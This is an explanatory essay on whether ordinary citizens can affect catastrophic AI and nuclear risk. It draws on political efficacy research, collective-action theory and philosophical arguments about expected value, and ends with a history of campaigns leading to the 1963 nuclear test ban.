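# Whether individuals can influence catastrophic technological risk, and how that belief affects political action

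## What does it mean to have agency over a catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology kills a large share of humanity or permanently damages civilisation. Nuclear weapons are the familiar case, and some of the people who build artificial intelligence now say that it may be another. Very few people hold public offices or company posts that let them steer these technologies. Everyone else is an ordinary citizen, with a vote, a voice, money and a job, but no public office and no post at an AI company. Political scientists and psychologists have studied for about seventy years whether ordinary citizens believe they can influence events, and what they do when they believe they cannot. Whether these beliefs are correct is a separate and harder question.

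Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Alden, Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that he had no influence over AI. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding, "It's going to evolve." He expected self-driving trucks to run day and night on Interstate 35 and take his job, and he brought up the film *The Terminator*. The agency's report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, covered a national poll in which 64 per cent of adults said that AI was developing too fast.

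That remark combines three questions. The first is whether Theusch can change what happens with AI by himself. He can hardly change it in any way he would notice, though a tiny change in the odds of a very large event may still be worth something. The second is whether people like him can change it together. Truck drivers have employers, senators and a share of the vote, and much depends on whether the people who decide about AI respond to them. The third is whether his belief affects what he does. He might vote and write letters anyway, out of duty or anger. Or he might stay at home, and if enough drivers did the same, their inaction would help make the belief true. He could be right about himself and wrong about drivers as a group, and he could act or not act in either case.

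### Risk and agency

Lawmakers disagree widely about how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic. In a US statute published on govinfo, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale. California's 2025 bill on the most capable AI models, SB 53, uses a far lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A citizen who helps to prevent 50 deaths, the toll of a terrible industrial accident, has done something worthwhile but has not necessarily affected the chance of losing a large share of humanity.

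Individual agency is a person's actual ability to change the probability of an outcome, alone or by adding to what others do. The definition is based on probability because whether the outcome occurs is a poor test of agency. Someone who helps lower the chance of a disaster from 5 to 4.99 per cent has exercised agency even if the disaster still happens, or would not have happened anyway.

The psychologist Albert Bandura (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, described an agent as someone who intentionally produces certain effects by acting. People act directly on what they personally control. Where institutions hold the control, people act by proxy, influencing others who have the resources and knowledge to act for them. They also act collectively, by pooling what they have. Nearly everything that a citizen can do about AI is proxy or collective action. Theusch cannot stop a company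 from training a model, but he can press a senator, or join others who do. The drawback of proxy control, which Bandura (1982) identified in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, is that a person's security then depends on the competence and favour of somebody else.

Perceived efficacy is the belief that action can bring about a desired result, and it can overstate or understate a person's actual agency. *Political efficacy* (Daudt, van der Maesen and Mokken, 1968) adopts a distinction made by the American political scientists David Easton and Jack Dennis between efficacy as a norm, as a feeling and as actual conduct. Democracies teach their members that they ought to feel able to act, and where this teaching succeeds, people with "infinitesimally small means" of real influence can still feel powerful. But in a 1966 survey of 1,513 Amsterdam voters, Daudt and his colleagues found that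 people who had run into the limits of their influence felt less efficacious than their schooling would predict. A person who reports feeling powerless may therefore be misjudging the situation or describing it accurately, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

### Where the idea of efficacy comes from

The political concept is older. Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller introduced it in *The Voter Decides* (1954), their study of the 1952 US presidential election. They reasoned that an attractive candidate or a pressing issue could explain turnout in a single year, but that trends over decades seemed to require a more lasting attitude. They defined this attitude as a feeling that politics and society can change, and that a single citizen "can play a part in bringing about this change" (quoted in Saris and Torcal, *Alternative measurement procedures and models for Political Efficacy*,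 2009). Robert Lane argued in 1959 that this feeling has two components, an image of oneself and an image of democratic government. George Balch showed in 1974 that survey answers do divide this way.

Bandura came to the concept of self-efficacy from the treatment of phobias. *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977) separated two expectations that earlier work had tended to blur. An outcome expectation is a person's estimate that a behaviour will lead to certain results. An efficacy expectation is the conviction that one can carry the behaviour out. Someone may be sure that a good speech at a town meeting would change minds, but just as sure that they couldn't give one. A practised speaker may be confident of giving a good speech but think that the council has already decided.

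People who doubt their own ability and people who expect no response may both stay silent, but they need different help, as Bandura pointed out in 1982. Practice and instruction can overcome self-doubt, but they don't help someone who expects no response, because the social environment has to change. Bandura expected that, over time, confident people facing an unresponsive system would tend to become resentful, protest and try to change it, while people who doubt themselves and see nobody else succeed would become apathetic. To support this, he cited studies in which activists believed more strongly than non-participants that they could influence events. Those studies don't show whether the belief produced the activism or resulted from it.

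### Four kinds of efficacy, and fatalism

Internal efficacy is the belief that one understands politics well enough to take part. Survey researchers measure it with questions such as whether politics sometimes seems too complicated to follow. A voter who has read about a bill on testing AI models and feels able to question a candidate about it has internal efficacy on that issue, unlike one who thinks only engineers are entitled to an opinion. Technology makes this belief harder to hold. Bandura wrote in 1982 that complex technologies regulate much of modern life, but most people neither understand them nor think they can influence them, so they grudgingly hand control to specialists.

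External efficacy is the belief that government responds to what citizens ask. Surveys usually measure it with the statement "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think", and people who disagree score high. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who appeared in the same Los Angeles Times report as Theusch, would probably score low. She uses AI to prepare lessons, worries about its effects on children, and said of the politicians in Washington, "You're all just sitting there." But she is far from resigned, since she also said that "we need to try to do something".

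Saris and Torcal think internal and external efficacy differ so much that "political efficacy" should name a field of research rather than a single variable. In the studies they review, internal efficacy is more closely associated with political participation, and external efficacy with trust in government. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of research on why people mobilise, describes external efficacy as faith and trust in government, which is a looser idea than responsiveness. A citizen can trust a government to handle AI well while assuming that it would ignore her letters, in which case she has little reason to write any.

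Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. Truck drivers have it if they think their union could win a rule requiring a human in every self-driving truck. Participative efficacy is the belief that one's own contribution adds to the group's chance of success, so a driver has it if he thinks his turning up makes the union more likely to win that rule. Researchers kept finding that people with more confidence in their group were more likely to join in, even though a purely self-interested person who is confident that the group will win should stay at home and let the others do the work (the collective action problem). To explain this, Van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas (2013), in *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*, proposed that many of these people also think their own part counts. In three correlational studies, participative efficacy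 predicted collective action in its own right, but this does not establish that the belief moved anyone to act.

These beliefs mean little until we specify what they are about. *Believing That We Can Change Our World for the Better* (Hamann, Wullenkord and colleagues, 2024) classifies efficacy beliefs by agent (who acts), action (what they do) and aim (what the action is supposed to achieve). A person may be certain that he can call his representative's office, fairly hopeful that a thousand calls would shift a vote in Congress, and convinced that no vote in Congress will stop dangerous AI. A poll question that asks only whether he feels "able to make a difference" can't distinguish these three beliefs.

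Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. *Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljic, 2025) places fatalism and efficacy at opposite ends of a single scale of perceived control. This scale needs some care when applied to AI, because a person can be fatalistic about the technology without thinking badly of the government or of himself. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that the technology "progresses fast on its own" once it has started, and the speed did not bother her. People can also see AI as inevitable and still want restraint. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, a majority of Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, while just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its developers could show that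 it was safe.

### Who decides, and how a citizen can reach them

The leaders of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, decide what to train and when to release it. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Investors pay for chips and data centres and expect a return. Legislators can pass laws that bind the companies. Members of both US parties had proposed measures by October, though Pointer thought none were likely to advance soon, with Congress in recess before the midterm elections.

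National governments also make these decisions, partly in response to one another. President Trump dismissed calls for more regulation, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China, and the major companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. This rivalry puts part of the decision beyond any single electorate's reach, since Americans cannot vote on Chinese policy. American respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey preferred a different arrangement. They most often wanted international scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops, with companies ranking fourth.

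An ordinary citizen can influence the people who make decisions about AI in three ways. Lobbying, which here includes letters, phone calls and meetings, reaches legislators and their staff. Votes and protest affect who holds office and what officeholders are afraid of. Citizens can also put pressure on companies as customers and workers. A customer can cancel a subscription, a worker can object to an employer's use of AI or turn down a job at an AI laboratory, and investors will notice if enough people do. Companies lobby too. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (August 2023) described how OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its rules. The article also covered a poll in which 72 per cent of American voters wanted AI development to slow. A majority for caution therefore existed at least three years ago, but it can only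 affect AI development through the people who make the decisions.

### Influence over a policy and reduction of a risk

Suppose that a campaign succeeds and the law passes. The citizens behind it have shown influence, provided that the law would not have passed without them. The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action is the action's counterfactual effect. They have reduced the risk only if the law makes catastrophe less likely, and this needs evidence of an altogether different sort, about the technology and about how companies and rival governments react. Where an action affects the risk only by way of one policy, the two parts multiply:

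*change in risk = change in the chance that the policy passes × (risk with the policy − risk without it)*

Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 40 to 50 per cent, and the bill would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 4.9 per cent. The campaign has then cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. If the bill does nothing for safety, the campaigners have just as much influence over whether it passes, but they haven't reduced the risk. If the bill drives development towards less careful companies and raises the risk to 5.1 per cent, the campaign has increased the risk by one in 10,000. Opponents of a slowdown have something close to this in mind when they warn that China would pull ahead.

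California's SB 53 shows how many steps can separate winning a policy from reducing a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025 to put those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Disclosure may well help, but a company does not lower catastrophic risk just by publishing how it assesses it. Somebody has to read the disclosure, recognise a danger in it and have the power and the will to act. A citizen who campaigned for SB 53 could truthfully claim to have helped win a policy, but would need to show that each of those further steps had happened before claiming that anyone was safer.

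People can also use their influence to increase a risk. In the October 2026 poll, 8 per cent of American adults thought that AI was moving too slowly. If they organised and won faster approval for new data centres, they would be fully exercising agency, but anyone who thinks that speed adds to the danger would conclude that they had increased the risk.

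## Can one contribution matter when millions decide the outcome?

Ron Theusch's remark that he can do nothing to control AI has a counterpart in economic theory. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) models citizens who act only when they expect to gain more than they give up. Each citizen favours the party that would leave him better off, but voting and learning what the parties propose both take time. He weighs that time against his gain from the right party's victory, multiplied by the chance that his own vote brings it about. In a large electorate, that chance is so small that even a little time outweighs the expected gain. A rational citizen will therefore rarely vote, and he also has little reason to study a bill on AI, since nothing he learns will change the result.

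Millions of people vote anyway, which political scientists call the paradox of voting. Downs himself seems to have found the result perplexing, and suggested that people might vote simply to support democracy. This explanation doesn't quite work on his own assumptions, because democracy would also survive one person not voting.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made a similar argument about unions, farm lobbies and cartels. It argued that people who pursue their own interests will not necessarily organise to pursue a common one, contrary to what social scientists had generally assumed. Suppose that a new law would benefit every truck driver. A driver who campaigns for it gives up his own weekends, but if the law passes, every driver benefits, including those who didn't help. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which all gain if enough people act, but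 each gains by leaving the effort to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Even if all the drivers agree on the law and how to get it passed, they may all leave the campaigning to others.

Olson allowed for exceptions. Members of small groups may contribute to the common good, though usually less than would be best for them all. Large groups act if somebody coerces their members, as a union does by making membership compulsory, or if contributors get a separate benefit that others don't. The argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. It concerns self-interested people pursuing mainly economic aims, and Olson thought it not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. A campaign to prevent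 human extinction is more like those groups than like a cartel. The few frontier AI companies, however, are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise most easily.

An altruist escapes Olson's problem because she counts the benefit to everybody, not only to herself, but she may still wonder whether acting has any point. In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveyed the moral principles that might oblige an individual to cut greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that no defensible principle does. His test case was a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, just for fun. The climate seems to be the same with or without the drive, which weakens the obvious objection that it harms others. He still accepted that it is morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people who refrain deserve praise.

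According to the Oxford University Press self-quiz on the essay, he did not think individuals bear most of the responsibility for global warming. He held that governments can mitigate it. Nearly everyone would say the same about AI. But governments act partly because citizens press them to, and one letter seems to have as little effect on a government as one drive seems to have on the climate.

### Small chances of large effects

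Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, replied to philosophers who thought that a person trying to do the most good should ignore very tiny chances. His example was a US presidential election in which one candidate would be better for the country. On one estimate, a voter had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. There were 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would bring the average American a benefit of *b*, the expected benefit of the vote is *b* × 200 million ÷ 100 million, or 2*b*. The vote is worth casting if *b* is more than half the burden of voting. Downs's citizen faces the same odds but counts only his own benefit, so his expected benefit is *b* ÷ 100 million. The paradox of voting thus depends as much on whose benefits the voter cares about as on how small the chance is.

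The reasoning applies to any act that might tip an outcome. The pivotal probability, *p*, is the chance that one vote, letter or purchase does so. With probability *p* the act produces the whole difference between the two outcomes, *D*, and with probability 1 − *p* it produces nothing. The expected benefit is *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0, which leaves *p* × *D*. Subtracting the cost gives:

*expected value of an act = pivotal probability × difference at stake − cost of acting*

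Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated *p* for the 2008 American presidential election using state-by-state forecasts from a week before the vote. For each state, they multiplied the probability that its electoral votes would be necessary to win by the probability that its vote would be tied in that case. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency, but in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million. If the better candidate were worth $1,000 (an invented figure) to the average American, a voter with average odds could expect to gain less than two thousandths of a cent personally by voting, while the expected benefit to a population of 300 million would be about $5,000.

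The 2008 odds were not unusual. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a short proof that the chance of deciding a simple election cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. Suppose there are a million voters and the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The underdog wins in about 500,000 of the possible vote counts, so each of those counts has an average probability of 1 in 5 million. If the peak lies on the favourite's side, a tie is closer to it than any of those counts, so the probability of a tie is at least 1 in 5 million. As the electorate grows, the chance of deciding the result shrinks roughly in proportion, but the number of people affected grows at the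 same rate.

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, extended the argument to shopping. A butcher might order another crate of 25 chickens only after selling 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. In expectation she is responsible for one chicken, as she would be if the butcher replaced each chicken as it sold. Kagan argues that the size of the crate doesn't affect this result, because if the butcher orders *T* chickens after every *T* sales, the customer has a 1 in *T* chance of affecting *T* chickens.

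### One letter about an AI bill

An invented example shows what this reasoning implies for a catastrophic risk. Suppose that 10,000 people write to their legislators in support of a bill on AI safety, and that their letters together raise its chance of passing by 2 percentage points. If it passes, the bill cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by 0.1 percentage points. Then:

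*0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives saved in expectation if the bill passes*

*0.02 × 8,000,000 = 160,000 lives saved in expectation by the campaign*

*160,000 ÷ 10,000 = 16 lives saved in expectation by the average letter*

A given letter will almost certainly save nobody. If the letters all contribute equally, each has a 2 in a million chance of deciding whether the bill passes, and the bill has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that a given letter averts the end of humanity is therefore 2 in a billion. The expected number of lives saved is large only because so many lives are at stake.

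Both assumed effects could easily be far too large. If the letters raise the bill's chance by 0.02 percentage points instead of 2, and the bill cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points instead of 0.1, each effect is 100 times smaller and their product is 10,000 times smaller. The average letter then saves 0.0016 lives, or one life per 625 letters. At half an hour a letter, that is about eight working weeks of writing per life, which many people would still consider a good use of time.

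The bill might also backfire. If the original numbers hold, but the bill has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to 16 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 3.2 lives per letter. With both the smaller effects and the chance of backfiring, it falls to 0.00032, or one life for every 3,125 letters.

These results differ by a factor of up to 50,000. Nobody has the measurements to determine which is closest to the truth, and the research on how letters affect legislators covers only one of the inputs to the calculation. The arithmetic shows that one letter isn't necessarily worthless just because thousands of others exist, but it can't show that any particular letter is worth writing.

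### When the average misleads

The figure of 16 lives comes from dividing the campaign's whole effect by the number of letters. Such averages can mislead, as Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people standing on a platform will lift them out. Five people are available, but one of them could instead save ten other lives alone. If each rescuer on the platform takes credit for an equal share, all five should stay, because a fifth of a hundred lives is twenty, which is more than ten. The ten others would then die needlessly. The fifth rescuer should instead compare the total number of people who would live if he stayed, which is 100, with the total if he left, which is 110.

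A letter writer should ask the same question, and her answer will depend on what the others do. Suppose the first 1,000 letters alert legislators to the issue and add 1.5 of the 2 percentage points, while the next 9,000 add the remaining 0.5. The average is still 16 lives a letter, but each letter adds 120 lives in expectation if the total stays below 1,000, and about 4 if it goes well beyond that. Posting early doesn't help, because only the total matters. The same is true in Kagan's chicken example. If the shop sells 67 chickens that day, even the customer who bought the fiftieth made no difference, because without her the next customer would have triggered the order. If 9,999 others are certain to write, every writer adds about 4 lives, and if a campaign looks likely to stall at 500, every writer adds 120. A letter can therefore be worth much more in a neglected campaign than in a popular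 one, provided a small number of letters can have any effect at all.

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, gave a more damaging version of the objection. He imagined a man named Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next time. Given his sales record, one customer has almost no chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts, because the unsold stock absorbs the effect of any single purchase. Yet Kagan's reasoning appears to give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so.

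Budolfson argued that real supply chains contain such buffers at every stage. Supermarkets and wholesalers discard some meat anyway, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land, their finances and the price of feed. He also argued that switching off the lights at home reduces demand by too little for a power company to detect, so the expected effect on production is nearer to zero than to the average. The mistake, he wrote, is to assume that each of *n* contributors must have a 1 in *n* chance of tipping the result. That holds only for someone who has no idea where the threshold is, and people usually know something about it.

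Elections are less well buffered than T-shirt production because polls leave doubt about the margin, and Budolfson acknowledged that voters may lack the reliable information his argument needs. In legislation, pressure from constituents might tip a bill that is one or two votes short when a few members are undecided, but another letter will almost certainly make no difference to a bill that needs 60 senators and has only 35. The worked example avoids the 1 in *n* step because it starts with an assumed effect on the chance of passage. A realistic estimate of that effect would already account for the senators who will not change their votes, but it might be well below 2 percentage points.

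In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell argued that buffers don't usually make individuals powerless where groups are powerful, because a buffer counts against the group too. If a campaign can't expect to breach a buffer with fewer than 50,000 letters and will produce only 10,000, the campaign is as futile as a single letter. This argument is convincing for campaigns that fall well short, but weaker for those with far more people than they need. If 100,000 people write and 50,000 would have been ample, they achieve something together that none of them affects alone, and anyone who knew the numbers in advance would be in the position of the fifth rescuer.

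### Doubt about the direction, and about tiny probabilities

A person can also accept that her letter might change whether the bill passes and still doubt that it would do any good. This objection is not about her lack of influence, since it would apply equally to a senator who held the deciding vote. Some philosophers generalise it into a worry about cluelessness, which is that every act has consequences stretching into the distant future and nobody can know whether they are good or bad on balance. *Utilitarianism.net*'s essay *The Cluelessness Objection* describes the natural response, which is to judge acts by their expected consequences. This response relies on a distinction between visible consequences, which people can foresee to some degree, and invisible ones, about which they know nothing. If there is no more reason to expect the invisible consequences to be bad than good, they cancel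 out, and the act can be judged by its visible ones.

For an AI bill this is only partly reassuring, because people can name ways it might backfire and argue about how likely they are. In the worked example, the expected benefit reaches zero when the chance of backfiring is 50 per cent, and above that the letter does harm in expectation. If a bill that backfires would do twice as much damage as a successful one does good, the break-even point falls to one in three. At a 40 per cent chance of backfiring, each letter would then cause 3.2 deaths on average. More letters would add to the expected harm, so time spent finding out what a bill would do may be worth more than time spent promoting it. Downs's citizen, who saw no reason to inform himself, would be unable to tell whether his letter did good or harm in expectation.

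The other source of unease is how small the chance is, at 2 in a billion. Under several decision theories, people should ignore outcomes that are improbable enough, a strategy that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting". Risk is a problem for moral theories that absolutely forbid certain acts, because almost any act carries some slight chance of violating the prohibition, and discounting allows that chance to be ignored. It also protects people from being talked into anything by someone who describes a big enough disaster.

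Parfit thought that ignoring tiny chances was clearly a mistake when the stakes are high or the same chance recurs many times. He wrote that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore the same chance of killing a million people. If each of many components in many reactors has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and engineers ignore all of these chances, there will be a catastrophe fairly soon.

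Letters raise the same difficulty. A discounter who ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million would give no weight to a single letter, at 2 in a billion. But 10,000 letters together have a 1 in 50,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, well above the cut-off. The discounter would then value the letters at 160,000 expected lives as a group but at nothing one at a time, and needs a reason to choose one way of counting over the other. Parfit's engineer does have an advantage over the letter writer, because reactor designers can test components and learn how often they fail. The probability that a bill prevents a catastrophe is a guess, and even a badly inflated guess yields an impressive number when multiplied by 8 billion lives. It seems right to include small probabilities in the calculation, but to place little trust in the result when no evidence supports them.

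### Helping without making the difference

All of these calculations assume that one contribution could tip the result, which may not always be true. One possible exception is an example of Parfit's, which Julia Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) uses in slightly modified form. Ten thousand men lie in the desert in painful thirst. Ten thousand people at the desert's edge each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among the men. If most people pour, the men's suffering ends. But one pint gives each man only one extra drop, which seems too little to feel.

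Kagan argues that many acts can't together cause a harm if none of them makes a perceptible difference. He considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by an amount the victim supposedly can't notice. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when all of them are on. If no single switch changed how he felt, his answer would never change. At least one switch must therefore make a perceptible difference, and anyone who flips a switch risks making that difference. By contrast, *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, defends the idea that some collective harms have no sharp cut-off, so there may be no fact of the matter about whether a marginal contribution plays any causal role.

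Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers a way to justify pouring the water without settling that dispute. She accepts that one pint may make no difference to the men, but denies that it must therefore be useless. She separates causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that are superfluous. On her account, pouring can help if two outcomes are both still possible when the person pours: the men go without relief at least partly because too few people pour, or they get relief at least partly because enough do. Each pint could then be part of what determines whether the men get relief. If a rescue team is certain to arrive first with all the water the men need, the pint is superfluous.

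As Fanciullo points out in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Nefsky rejects the assumption that an act must make a difference to an outcome to play a non-superfluous part in bringing it about. Many people find that assumption hard to give up. If others will suffer exactly as much whether or not someone acts, it is natural to ask how the act helps them. Nefsky's account, like the calculation of expected value, also has to deal with weak reasons. She allows that a reason to help becomes weaker as the outcome gets closer to certain and as the contribution gets smaller. Writing a letter about a bill that will almost certainly fail might still help, in her sense, but the writer might have a stronger reason to keep her evening free.

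Nefsky is more persuasive about why people need some account of this kind. A common alternative is that a citizen should write a letter because it makes her part of a worthy joint effort, even if the letter has no effect. But if the letter is useless, it is unclear why writing it counts as doing her part. And if only expressing solidarity mattered, holding up a banner for thirsty people would do just as well as giving them water, yet the reason to give water has to have something to do with relieving thirst.

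### Is there a duty to act?

Downs and Olson set out to explain what self-interested people do, so they leave open whether anyone has a duty to contribute. A citizen may have a duty to vote that Downs's model predicts he will neglect. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right about the Sunday drive, and if a letter likewise has no traceable effect, then writing one is admirable but not obligatory. Parfit and Kagan would answer that each act has a small chance of making a difference, and that this chance is a reason to write whenever the expected benefit outweighs the burden. Their argument also implies that this reason is sometimes absent. Kagan imagines a phone call that reliably tells him his purchase of a chicken will not trigger another order, and he accepts that the case against buying it then disappears, leaving aside any influence he has on other shoppers. Similarly, a citizen who knows that her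 senator will vote for the bill whatever she does has no reason of this sort to write to that senator about it.

In an earlier paper on greenhouse gas emissions, Budolfson defends the familiar idea that, properly understood, nobody has to do what they know to be both burdensome and futile, and rejects the views of both Parfit and Sinnott-Armstrong. But very few citizens know that a letter would be futile. Most only suspect it, so there is still some chance of success to weigh against half an hour's work. Nefsky holds that the uncertainty itself gives the citizen a reason to write, as long as letters could be part of what decides the matter, though she does not hold that this reason always outweighs others. People who discount tiny probabilities would say that one letter's chance of averting a catastrophe is too small to create a duty, although they might think differently about someone who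 could organise ten thousand letters.

Parfit also gives a reason for duty that does not depend on a person's chance of changing the result. An act that benefits nobody by itself can still be a duty, he argues, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit others. If five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough, they save the hundred miners together, even though the miners would have lived without any one of them. A sixth person has no duty to climb on, and someone who knows that the platform already has enough people should go where there are too few. A supporter of AI regulation who sees that one bill is attracting many letters could likewise write about a bill that has received little attention.

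## Did citizens change the course of nuclear weapons?

The value of a letter or a march depends on whether campaigns can change what governments do, and people have tried longest with nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s, millions of people have marched, petitioned and voted against these weapons. In that time, governments stopped testing them in the atmosphere, destroyed a whole class of missiles and dismantled most of their warheads. Historians disagree about how much of this the protesters caused.

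The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises the view of Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement. He argues that public opinion, driven by the movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons over some sixty years. Jeffrey Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a smaller effect, based on his research on American policy. Protest could push arms control onto the government's agenda, but it had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. Others doubt that the protests mattered much and credit the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, the reforming Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, Western rearmament or the cost of the arms race.

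### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air. The fallout contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium, so it passed through cows' milk into children's bones and teeth. For the Baby Tooth Survey, scientists and volunteers in St Louis asked parents for their children's baby teeth, and the Washington University dental school measured the strontium in them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the survey suggested that the average St Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That figure can't have influenced the 1963 test ban, because children born that year kept their baby teeth until about the end of the decade. But the survey had earlier results, and the physician Eric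 Reiss presented findings to the Senate in support of the treaty.

Other campaigners appealed directly to politicians. Norman Cousins, the editor of a national magazine, helped persuade Adlai Stevenson to call for a halt to nuclear testing in his 1956 presidential campaign. The next year Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. In October 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they negotiated. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, calls public concern a key factor behind this pause, and Knopf's research on President Dwight Eisenhower supports this view. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as the "Atoms for Peace" proposal. Protest at home and abroad led his administration to conclude that ending tests had to be the first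 subject of any talks.

The pause lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961, and the United States and Britain soon followed. On 22 September Dagmar Wilson invited a few women to her Washington home, and they decided to call a one-day strike. They spread the word by telephone and chain letter, and on 1 November women in 60 cities took part. The usual figure of 50,000 strikers came from the organisers, and Amy Swerdlow, a member who later wrote the group's history, could not verify it. In *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kathy Crandall Robinson (2021) describes how the women then constantly visited members of Congress, called for boycotts of fresh milk, and sent a delegation of 50 to the disarmament talks in Geneva. At first, this had no visible effect. In the 16 months after testing resumed, the two superpowers conducted more tests than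 in the previous 16 years.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the superpowers nearly went to war over Soviet missiles on the island. That winter Cousins went to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Pope John XXIII had asked him to discuss relations with the Vatican, and President John F. Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that Washington wanted a test ban. The test ban talks then stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. Cousins went back in April 1963, spent six hours with an angry Khrushchev, and persuaded him to treat the dispute as a misunderstanding. He also urged Kennedy to give a speech offering a new approach to the Soviet people, and wrote a draft of it. Kennedy spoke at American University on 10 June. Negotiators reached agreement on 25 July, after only 12 days of talks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

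The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the test ban better than the protests do, since people had been protesting for years. Even Wittner says the crisis gave new impetus to the effort to reach a ban. But the crisis doesn't explain why a test ban was the agreement within reach. Two frightened governments might have settled for the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which they also set up in the summer of 1963. They were already negotiating about tests, partly because the campaign against fallout had made testing a political problem.

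Several insiders credited the campaigners. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, wrote in his memoir that the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech on its own. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that Cousins's April meeting "helped to make history". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, rather than the arms controllers inside government, with persuading Kennedy. Wiesner was speaking years later, and such recollections are often generous, but he was playing down the role of insiders like himself.

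Wittner admits that Cousins was hardly an ordinary citizen, but argues that leading a movement magnified his influence. The terms of the treaty also fit Knopf's account. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. This addressed parents' worries about fallout, but it also removed the need for inspections, which worried the Kremlin, so the negotiators might well have agreed on the same terms even if no parents had complained. Campaigners became useful again when the treaty reached the Senate. Cousins and Kennedy planned the public campaign for ratification together, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

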